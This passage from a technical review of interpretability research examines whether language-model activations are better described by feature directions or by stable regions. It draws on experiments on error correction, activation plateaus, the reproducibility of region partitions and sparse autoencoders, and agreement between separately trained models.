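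She also demonstrated the problem in a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Each of her 300 prompts consisted of a number and two different colours, as in "40 (blue) red", with 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of red, blue and yellow. She recorded the activation at the final word in layer 12. Coarse partitioning gave three regions that matched the final colour exactly, and finer partitioning gave six that separated the ordered pairs. None of the settings she reported grouped the prompts by the colour in brackets.

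In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse partition had one region for red and one for blue. The finer partition split each region in two, so yellow appeared in one region with red and in another with blue but never had its own region.

In the three-region partition, the nearest region always corresponded to the final colour, the second nearest to the colour in brackets, and the third to the missing colour. The distances to all three regions therefore identify both colours, but using them means no longer describing an activation by the region it belongs to. Rumbelow did not test whether an SAE would find a single direction for yellow in brackets, so her experiment shows a weakness of regions but does not show that directions do better.

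The mixture model of Shafran and colleagues needs fewer regions to represent combinations of properties because it describes an activation by a region and an offset within it. Ten colour regions could each have offsets for language and role. But the model learns the offsets separately in each region, so it could represent "French" ten times, and a researcher would have to discover that the ten offsets mean the same thing.

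### Why computing in superposition requires error correction

The counting argument favours directions only if networks use them. The main theoretical reason to connect directions with stable regions comes from work on computation in superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and computes new features from them.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must work out, for every pair of on/off features, whether both are on. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

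The alternative needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a small random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are on. To compute whether features A and B are both on, the next step averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average error stays small as long as few features are on at once.

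Interference already affects the inputs if they are in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as about √(k/d) when k features are on in a space of d dimensions and the feature directions are random. With 100 of 20,000 features on in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16. A feature should read 0 when off and 1 when on, so 0.5 is a natural cut-off. Interference would have to be 3.2 times its typical size to push an off feature past 0.5. That is rare for any one feature, but about 14 of the 19,900 off features would still read as on.

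The number of active features therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to get all the pairs right with high probability. If it reads m random feature directions and uses the same weights and the best common threshold for every pair, the number is approximately

k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

For 20,000 features, the formula gives about 1,200 dimensions if 10 are on and 18,400 if 100 are on. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of very large networks. A model with a few thousand dimensions probably could not compute all the pairs reliably with 100 random features on at once, though reliable computation might be possible if the features were better arranged or the model computed only some of the pairs.

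Errors are more serious in a deep network because each layer computes with the errors of the one before. If each layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.05 would grow to 0.15 after one layer, 0.45 after two and 1.35 after three, which is larger than the signal. Hänni and colleagues solved this by placing an error-correction layer after each computing layer, which takes in on/off features with small errors and returns the same features with much smaller errors.

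The effect is similar to rounding, in that a reading of 0.1 moves towards 0 and one of 0.9 moves towards 1. A small disturbance in a random direction makes slight changes to thousands of readings, and the correction layer removes most of them. A disturbance of the same size along one feature direction can push that feature past its cut-off, and the network then treats the feature as present.

Rounding would produce stable regions automatically. Activations that round to the same pattern of features would lead to nearly the same output, and the output would change abruptly wherever a feature crossed its cut-off. In the colour example, 19 cut-offs would determine the borders of all 200 regions, so it would be simpler to describe the cut-offs than to map the regions one at a time.

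This explanation assumes that features are sparse and take only two values. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take many values and that many may not be sparse. They also found that the ANDs of input features can be read from a layer with random weights, even though nothing in the network uses them. Researchers can therefore find a direction for a concept that plays no part in the model's later computation.

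### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested two of the theory's predictions on GPT2-small. If later layers correct errors, natural activations should lie on plateaus. If that correction preserves features, moving an activation towards a feature should take it off the plateau sooner than moving it in a random direction.

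Heimersheim used ten-token texts and changed the last token's activation before the model's second layer. He measured the effect on the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. For comparison, he generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. When he rotated natural activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas with artificial activations they began to change immediately.

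One experiment tested sensitive directions by moving a natural activation towards another natural activation. The two should differ in perhaps a few hundred features, so this concentrates the change in fewer features than a random direction does. The plateaus were shorter in these directions, as the theory predicts. But the comparison depended heavily on the choice of random directions, since uniformly random ones had much less effect than ones that matched the covariance of natural activations.

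That difficulty soon weakened the second result. Later in 2024, Lee and Heimersheim studied sensitive directions with an improved baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that baseline effects might explain much of the difference he had found. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), by Giglemiani and colleagues, took up his proposal to construct activations from SAE features and check whether they also have plateaus.

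A commenter in the online discussion argued that plateaus do not require superposition. A model that works well must give similar answers to slightly different versions of a text, so small changes around natural activations should have little effect. If the model reads information along certain directions, changes along those directions should matter more than changes in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to all of them.

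Heimersheim agreed that his results did not distinguish between models with and without superposition. He replied that the argument explains why a good model should be insensitive to small changes but not how it achieves this. When he disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between natural and random disturbances disappeared. This suggests that the layers in between produce the difference, whatever the reason. Hänni and colleagues also describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only "weak evidence" of error correction.

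### Corrections between neighbouring layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* provides evidence of correction in newer models. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in five of seven model families partly cancel the contribution of the layer immediately before, while the contributions of layers further apart do not usually oppose each other.

The cancellation is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern 5 percent of the way through, but by 21 percent one had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, they counted a correction whenever two neighbouring contributions had a cosine similarity below −0.1. Line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. The researchers suggest that models correct more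 where a token's meaning depends heavily on its context. In long Wikipedia texts, each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction per token.

They interpret the pattern as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. This interpretation describes the corrections in terms of directions and subspaces, so it suits the view that features are the basic units. But propose-and-reject changes the set of features, whereas the correction layers in the theory of Hänni and colleagues preserve the set and remove interference.

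The finding is also a problem for directions, because an SAE trained on one layer's output could find a feature that the next layer deletes. A clear direction is therefore not necessarily a lasting part of the model's computation.

### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim developed a more specific test in June 2026. They reasoned that if error correction protects features, a model should respond more to a disturbance along one feature direction than to an equally large disturbance split between two. They call this effect feature-specific error correction. Unlike a plateau, it depends on direction, so general insensitivity to small changes doesn't explain it.

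For each pair of directions, they applied the rotation procedure described earlier to each direction alone and to mixtures of the two. They usually rotated the activation at layer 2 and took the median response over 30 short web texts. They then found the angle at which the response crossed the pair's threshold and the activation left its plateau.

Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold. Let a₁ and b₁ be the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the number p that best satisfies

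(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1.

Dividing by a₁ and b₁ removes any difference in how sensitive the model is to each direction alone, so p measures only how the model responds to mixtures.

Suppose the units are such that a pure step of length 1 along either direction just leaves the plateau. An equal mixture of length 1 contains 0.71 of each direction. Its effective size is its Lᵖ norm,

(0.71^p + 0.71^p)^(1/p).

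At p = 4, each term is 0.25, their sum is 0.5, and the fourth root of 0.5 is 0.84. The mixture therefore counts as 0.84 of a pure step of the same length, so it must be 1.19 times as long as a pure step to leave the plateau.

| p | Effective size of an equal mixture of length 1 | Length needed to leave the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
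| Very large | 0.71 | 1.41 |

At p = 2, the formula describes a circle in these units. The plateau ends at the same distance in every direction in the plane, so the two chosen directions are no more special than any other pair. Above 2, the circle bulges towards a square, and the plateau ends soonest along the two chosen directions. When p is very large, each of the two has an independent cut-off, as in the rounding example.

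The difference between p = 2 and p > 2 also matters for superposition. At p = 2, the response to a disturbance v depends on a sum of squares, which can be written as vᵀAv for some matrix A. In a space of d dimensions, such a matrix has at most d perpendicular directions with their own sensitivities, and these determine the response in every other direction, so it cannot single out thousands more features than dimensions. A value of p above 2 removes this limit, but doesn't prove that the network has that many features.

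### The fitted values

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions covered 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, without using labels. The SAE directions were the 33 most active features of a published SAE.

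The controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (PCA), and average differences between unrelated prompts. The last control is the strictest, because it differs from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
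| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Unrelated differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions are clearly separate from the controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals.

The contrastive result also held in the five other models the researchers tested, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Aya and Yi families, where p was again about 2.3. It held, too, when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of response. Across all these variations, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

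The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5 percent further than a pure step to leave the plateau. If a pure step left it at 30 degrees, the mixture would leave it at about 31.5. The boundary is much closer to a circle than to the square that independent cut-offs would produce.

Imperfect candidate directions could explain the low values. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a toy network that removes noise from its inputs and has known features. It had 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which were active. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. It was between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, and 2 along random directions.

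In one version with 8,192 features, steps along two feature directions left the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3. Steps along an equal mixture of the two left it at 4.7, and steps in random directions left it at 5.9. The fitted p of 2.91 predicts that the mixture needs to be about 1.11 times as long as a pure step, which is close to the measured ratio.

The toy network shows that the method can detect known features and that misalignment lowers p. It doesn't show that language models have true features with p above 3, because low values of p could also occur if error correction were weak or only partly organised around directions. The network was very different from a language model, since its weights were random and the researchers adjusted only two overall scaling factors to make it remove noise.

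Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find new features by searching for high values of p, but in preliminary searches they found directions with high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature direction but not sufficient.

### The J-lens result

A follow-up cast doubt on whether p even needs to be above 2. Ferreira da Silva reported that he and Heimersheim had tested directions from J-lens, a method in a recent Anthropic paper that assigns a direction to each vocabulary token. They tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The test needs nearly perpendicular pairs, and only one pair of English words met the original similarity limit, so they relaxed it for English.

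The J-lens directions failed the test, although contrastive directions in the same model passed. The researchers concluded that J-lens directions probably don't align with the model's features. Since J-lens otherwise seemed to work well, they also became less confident in their test. Without knowing a real model's features, researchers can't independently determine which method is wrong.

### Replies from the region side

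The experimenters chose the directions that performed best. They selected concepts such as gender and wealth, then wrote or translated prompts to isolate them. A value of p above 2 shows that the model treats these contrasts differently from mixtures, but not that most of an activation consists of such directions. They also excluded 210 of the 528 possible contrastive pairs, mainly pairs of natural languages, because they were too similar. The test therefore covers the concepts that are easiest to separate into directions.

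A map of regions can also produce p above 2. Suppose an activation is at the centre of its region, (0, 0), and the neighbouring regions have centres at (2, 0) and (0, 2). If every point belongs to the nearest centre, the borders are at x = 1 and y = 1. A step along either axis leaves the region at length 1, while a step along an equal mixture of the two leaves it at (1, 1), at length 1.41. A very large p gives the same square boundary. A contrastive direction is the difference between two average activations, so it may just point from one region's centre to another's.

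Defenders of directions can answer that the researchers added the same direction to activations from 30 unrelated texts. If regions were arranged differently around each activation, a fixed direction would not consistently lead towards a neighbouring region, so regions could explain the result only if their arrangement repeated across the space. A shared set of feature directions would create that repetition. But the published value of p comes from medians over the 30 texts, which could hide large differences between texts.

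Some features may not be single directions. Rumbelow cites work by Engels and colleagues on features with more than one dimension. If a model arranged the months around a circle, it would need two directions to describe them, and neither would mean anything by itself. A mixture of the two could represent a month just as well as either direction alone. The test might then give p = 2, suggesting that there was no feature, even if the model used the circle constantly. Dividing the circle into twelve regions would give each month its own unit.

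Finally, error correction is compatible with both views. A network that rounds individual features will have stable regions, but, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge, a network could also return activations to familiar regions without using directions that are the same everywhere. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found also fit both views, because a barrier between two natural activations could be the cut-off of one feature or the edge of a region with no simpler description.

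### An experiment to separate the two views

The views make different predictions about whether the same border recurs for different words. In the colour example, if language is a direction with its own cut-off, moving an activation along that direction should change the model's output from English to French at the same value, whether the word means "red" or "blue" and whatever its grammatical role. If regions are more basic, the border's position and angle could differ from one colour to another.

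Researchers could measure the borders for some of the 200 combinations and use them to estimate the 19 directions and cut-offs. They could then predict the borders for the remaining combinations and check them against direct measurements. Accurate predictions would mean the regions add nothing to the list of directions. If the predictions failed while the borders within each region were consistent across different texts, the regions would contain information that the directions leave out.

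The comparison would have to allow for differences in overall sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the size of the response varied greatly between starting texts, but much of this variation affected all directions alike. Fitting one scaling factor for each text would remove this shared variation. The answer could also differ between features. For example, languages might follow a shared direction while months require separate regions.

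## Whether the same regions are found again

An explanation based on regions is useful to other researchers only if they can find the same regions. This is easy for the linear regions of a trained network, because its weights determine every border. It is harder for regions or directions extracted from a sample of activations, because these can also depend on the order of the data or the random initialization of the extraction method, which are not properties of the network.

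### How data order changes a partition

In Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning, data order can change the number of regions as well as their borders. For example, suppose three activations lie on a circle at 0°, 18° and 40°, and the threshold is 25°. If they are processed in that order, the activation at 40° is too far from the exemplar at 0° to join its region, so there are two regions. If the activation at 18° comes first, both others are close enough to join its region, so there is only one. This happens in two of the six possible orders, and the other four give two regions.

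Two builds with the same exemplars can also have different region means if they process the activations in different orders. In the order 40°, 18°, 0°, the activation at 18° joins the region at 40° because there is no exemplar at 0° yet, so the means are 29° and 0°. In the order 0°, 18°, 40°, it joins the region at 0°, and the means are 9° and 40°.

### Matching regions across five rebuilds

To measure the effect on a real model, Rumbelow built partitions of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from the same text collection in five different orders, keeping the centre fixed. She did this at each of three distance thresholds, which gave averages of 303, 1,237 and 4,934 regions.

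Regions have no natural numbering, so she had to decide which region in one build corresponds to which in another. She used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs items one-to-one to maximize their total similarity. Suppose one build has means at 0° and 30° and another has means at 20° and 60°. Pairing the two closest means, 30° and 20°, would leave 0° with 60°, for cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.50. The algorithm instead pairs 0° with 20° and 30° with 60°, for similarities of 0.94 and 0.87.

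A region's score is its average cosine similarity to its partners in the other four builds. Rumbelow's figures give an average score over all regions of about 0.70 for the coarsest partitions and 0.73 for the finest. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, while two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the builds clearly have something in common.

It is less clear how much of this agreement reflects clusters in the activations. The method guarantees some agreement, because every activation a build has processed lies within the threshold of some exemplar. Two builds that cover the same activations will therefore tend to have exemplars near each other, even if the activations are spread evenly. Rumbelow gives no chance baseline for the matched similarities. Rebuilding the partitions from synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance would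 provide one.

If one build has two regions where another has one, as in the circle example, one of the two has no match. Rumbelow also leaves missing matches out of a region's average and excludes regions that have no match at all, so a region's score doesn't fall when the region is missing from some builds.

### Predicting which regions recur

Rumbelow found that she could predict a region's score from a single build, using its number of members n and its coherence c. Coherence is the length of the average of the members' unit vectors, so it is 1 if they all point the same way and lower if they are spread out. The predictor is

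D = log₁₀(n c²).

The table shows the rank correlation between each quantity and a region's score, followed by the average scores of the 20% of regions with the lowest D and the 20% with the highest.

| Average number of regions | Coherence | Log of member count | D | Score, lowest fifth | Score, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 1,237 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
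| 303 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The correlation between D and the score is about 0.68 at every resolution, and the average score rises from about 0.60 in the lowest fifth of D values to about 0.81 in the highest. Adding coherence to the member count raises the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.05, so keeping the largest regions would work almost as well as keeping those with the highest D.

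A large, loose region can therefore have a better predicted score than a small, tight one, even though the tight one looks more like a natural unit. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a D of log₁₀(250), or 2.40. A region with 50 members and a coherence of 0.95 has a D of log₁₀(45.1), or 1.65, and would need about 277 members to match the loose one. Coherence alone is a poor guide to whether a region will be found again, partly because very small regions automatically have high coherence. A region with a single member has a coherence of exactly 1, whether or not any other build contains it.

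Rumbelow also writes that "small dense regions are stable", because any exemplar from such a region is close to all its other members. This is consistent with the table if "small" refers to a region's extent, not its member count. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.95 would have a D of 2.96, higher than either example.

Her argument for D is that averaging more members reduces the noise in a region's mean, and that the mean is also better determined when the members agree. But noise of this kind is too small to explain most of the instability. If two builds drew independent samples of n members from exactly the same region, the cosine similarity between their means would be about

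c² / (c² + (1 − c²)/n).

This figure is 0.997 for the large, loose region and 0.998 for the small, tight one, so sampling noise alone would slightly favour the tight region. Sampling noise would be a serious problem only for very small regions, such as one with 5 members and a coherence of 0.5, for which the figure is 0.63.

Even the highest fifth scored only 0.80 to 0.83, so most of the disagreement there probably comes from borders that moved between builds. Rumbelow considers this effect roughly uniform across regions, which would lower every score without changing the ranking. Member count may predict the score because a region with many members usually lies where activations are dense, and every build is likely to put an exemplar there.

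D is therefore useful for deciding which regions to trust first, but it doesn't give the probability that a region will recur. Filtering by D would also remove rare kinds of activation, which are sometimes what a researcher wants to find. The evidence comes from one layer of one model. The five builds differed only in data order, and using a different text collection would be a harder test.

### Correspondence between Gemma and Llama

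Rumbelow compared regions in Gemma-2-2B with regions in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' activation spaces have different dimensions, so she could not compute cosine similarities between them and used prompts to connect the regions instead.

She took the prompt that produced a Gemma region's exemplar and found the Llama region that contained it. She then looked up that Llama region's exemplar prompt in Gemma. If it fell in the original Gemma region, she counted the two regions as corresponding.

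Rumbelow built the partitions from the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. Averaged over all pairs of layers, about a third of Gemma's regions made the round trip, both before and after instruction tuning. For regions that contained only harmful prompts, the share rose from 19 to 44 percent after tuning. At the layers where the tuned models best separated harmful from harmless prompts, 25 of 37 such regions made the round trip. When she randomly re-paired the prompts between the models 2,000 times, an average of 2.9 regions made the round trip, and the maximum was 11.

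Two separately trained models therefore share some of the grouping, which is stronger evidence than agreement between rebuilds of one model. But each round trip depends on only two prompts, and the corresponding regions can have quite different members. Gemma's 37 harmful regions averaged 31.5 prompts each, while Llama's 91 averaged 12.9, so many of Gemma's regions must overlap with several of Llama's.

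### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Reproducibility is also a problem for directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

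Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

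The SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features appeared in only one. Overlap increased with longer training but decreased as the number of features grew, so a larger SAE doesn't necessarily come closer to a complete list of the model's features.

Shared features tended to be easier to interpret, though many unshared ones also had clear explanations. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list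 of the features the model truly uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the reference feature. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent (4 or fewer).

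The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is higher than the 42 percent for Pythia, but the criterion was easier to meet because it ignored encoder vectors and let several features match the same partner. The model and the part of it that the SAEs reconstructed were also different.

The share of stable features depended heavily on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature values for each activation. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature, and a HierarchicalTopK SAE must work with several values of k at once. The fourth type uses ReLU and the penalty described earlier on the sum of feature values. The last three columns are percentages.

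| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

These figures come from the researchers' comparison of SAE types. Another of their tables, covering several models and layers, lists 44.7 percent stable and 8.0 percent unstable for TopK SAEs of the same size at the same layer of GPT-2, so the exact shares should not carry much weight.

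In this comparison, the types with more stable features also rebuilt the activations less accurately. The model was the same in every row, so reproducibility depends on the method as well as the network. A method that always returned the same list of directions, whatever the model, would be perfectly reproducible but uninformative. Reproducibility is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the units describe the network well.

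Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to reduce the trade-off. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Training an ordinary TopK SAE for longer did not have the same effect, since about 8 percent of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

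### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

A feature can fail to recur even when two SAEs represent the same structure. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Non-negative combinations of either set can reach any point in the plane. But the cosine similarity between directions from different sets is at most 0.5, so none of the features would match at a threshold of 0.7.

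Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the instability in real SAEs. In an artificial test with 100 known features, they placed 20 in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the decoder vectors of unstable features effectively occupied about 500 of the 768 dimensions, while those of an equal number of stable features occupied about 620. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own.

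Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a random vector would have 65 percent of its squared length in any 500-dimensional subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run. It worked almost as well on another run. Unstable features therefore come from a particular part of the space, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

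A group of directions can be reproducible even when its members are not, which weakens the case for single directions as units. Similarly, in the Gaussian regions of Shafran and colleagues, only the subspace of offsets is well defined, not the ten directions within it. However, a subspace has no boundary, so these results do not support regions in particular.

Stable features were also easier to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then use the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features. Unstable features often responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11 percent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent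 for stable ones.

Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did. This was true even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely those features were active.

Researchers should measure reproducibility and interpretability separately, as a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 shows. SAEs trained on that model's activations still had many features with high interpretability scores, but few of those features recurred across runs. Researchers could not have told from the interpretability scores alone that the model was untrained.

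Similar decoder vectors also don't guarantee that two matched features have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test that compares the two features' effects on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Rumbelow matched region means without an equivalent test, so two matched regions could have quite different effects.

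### Measuring distances from half the coordinates

Raju's Shesha measures the stability of distance structure without finding units. It is the average rank correlation between the cosine distances computed from two random halves of the coordinates.

Raju gives an example small enough to work out by hand, with four activations and four coordinates.

| Activation | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
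|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| R | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| S | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

There are three ways to split the coordinates into pairs. Coordinates 1 and 2 contain the same numbers as 3 and 4, so the two halves give identical distances and the correlation is 1. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 also gives a correlation of 1, because the order of the coordinates within a half doesn't affect the distances.

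The remaining split puts coordinates 1 and 3 in one half and 2 and 4 in the other. On coordinates 1 and 3, P and Q are at distance 0, as are R and S, and every other pair is at distance 2. On coordinates 2 and 4, the pairs at distance 0 are P and R, and Q and S. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5, so the score is (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

The agreement arises because coordinates 3 and 4 are copies of 1 and 2. Principal component analysis would combine each coordinate with its copy and describe the four activations with two coordinates. This would preserve every distance in the full space, but the only possible split would compare one coordinate with the other, and the score would fall to −0.5. Rotating coordinates 1 and 3 by a suitable angle also preserves every distance and gives a score of about 0.17.

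The same thing happened in the larger rotation experiment in the introduction. The score fell to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1. CKA is a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations, and rotating either set does not change it.

Raju considers this dependence on the axes the point of the method. A researcher who plans to remove some coordinates, or train a probe on a subset of them, needs to know whether the remaining ones preserve the distances. But Raju accepts that the dependence is a concern when the axes are arbitrary. This applies strongly to the residual stream, where a low score could reflect only the axes that training happened to produce. A score for the neurons in an MLP would be easier to interpret.

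The score also depends on the data. DINOv2 scored 0.27 on one collection of everyday photographs and 0.95 on satellite images. A low score doesn't always cause problems in practice. On a collection of flower photographs, DINOv2 had the lowest average score of 36 model families, at 0.32. Yet when probes were trained on random halves of its coordinates, their accuracy varied less than in any other family. Raju found that this variation depended more consistently on how well the model's activations suited the task than on the score.

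Shesha's main limitation for judging regions is that it gives one number for a whole set of activations. A set with a high score could still contain an unstable area, and a set with a low score could contain a few clusters that every subset of coordinates preserves. Raju suggests that local versions could address this but does not develop one.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Whether separately trained models organise their activations in the same way depends on the criterion for sameness. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria by strength. The strictest requires all distances between activations to match, a weaker one requires only that the distances have the same order, and an even weaker one requires only that each activation have the same set of nearest neighbours. Squaring every distance, for example, would change the geometry but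 leave each activation's nearest neighbours the same.

The number of inputs also affects the measured agreement. With more inputs, each activation's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so comparing them becomes more sensitive to fine differences. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of the drop in agreement that another group reported on larger datasets.

They also studied a simplified mathematical model in which two learners have different training objectives. With enough data, the learners agreed on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves. Experiments with this model confirmed the main predictions, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions.

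If two models ranked the relevant distances in the same order, Exemplar Partitioning would produce nearly the same regions in both from the same sequence of texts, because the choice of nearest exemplar and the percentile threshold both depend mainly on that order. Agreement on nearest neighbours alone would not guarantee this.

There is much less evidence about output-stable regions. Janiak and colleagues found plateaus in several model families, and Finlayson and colleagues found basins in three, so the same kind of structure recurs. But neither study reports whether the same prompts share a region in different models, or in two copies of one model trained from different seeds. Researchers could test this by interpolating between the same pairs of prompts in each copy and checking whether a boundary separates the same pairs. They would use each copy's own activations, so they would not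 need to match coordinates between copies.

### Comparing the measures

The measures of stability in this literature change different things and require different things to stay the same.

| Measure | What changes | What should stay the same | What a high score does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope between two activations | The activation, along a straight path | The output, except at a sharp jump | That disturbances shrink, or that the region has one meaning |
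| Barrier height on a circular path | The activation's direction | The closeness of neighbouring activations, except at the barrier | That activations converge, or which difference between the texts matters |
| Fitted exponent p for pairs of directions | The mixture of two directions | The output, for longer along mixtures than along pure directions | That the directions are features of the model |
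| Recovery after replacing an activation | The activation, within a plane | Its later path through the layers | That the content of the text returns |
| Matched cosine of region means (Rumbelow) | The order of the data | The direction of each region's mean | That the borders recur, or that the output is constant inside them |
| D (Rumbelow) | Nothing, since it uses one build | Nothing, since it only predicts the matched cosine | The probability that a region will recur |
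| Round trip between models (Rumbelow) | The model | The region that an exemplar prompt returns to | That the two regions have the same members |
| Share of matched SAE features (Paulo and Belrose) | The SAE's starting weights | Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors | That the model uses the features |
| Recurrence rate of an SAE feature (Gerasimov and colleagues) | The SAE's starting weights | The feature's decoder vector | That the feature has a clear meaning |
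| Output test for matched features (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*) | The SAE's random seed | The effect of an edit on the output | That the same label fits both features |
| Shesha (Raju) | The half of the coordinates in use | The order of the distances between activations | That any particular region is stable, or that the score would survive a rotation |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Shi and colleagues) | The model | Each activation's nearest neighbours | That the distances also agree |

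## Whether a stable region has one meaning

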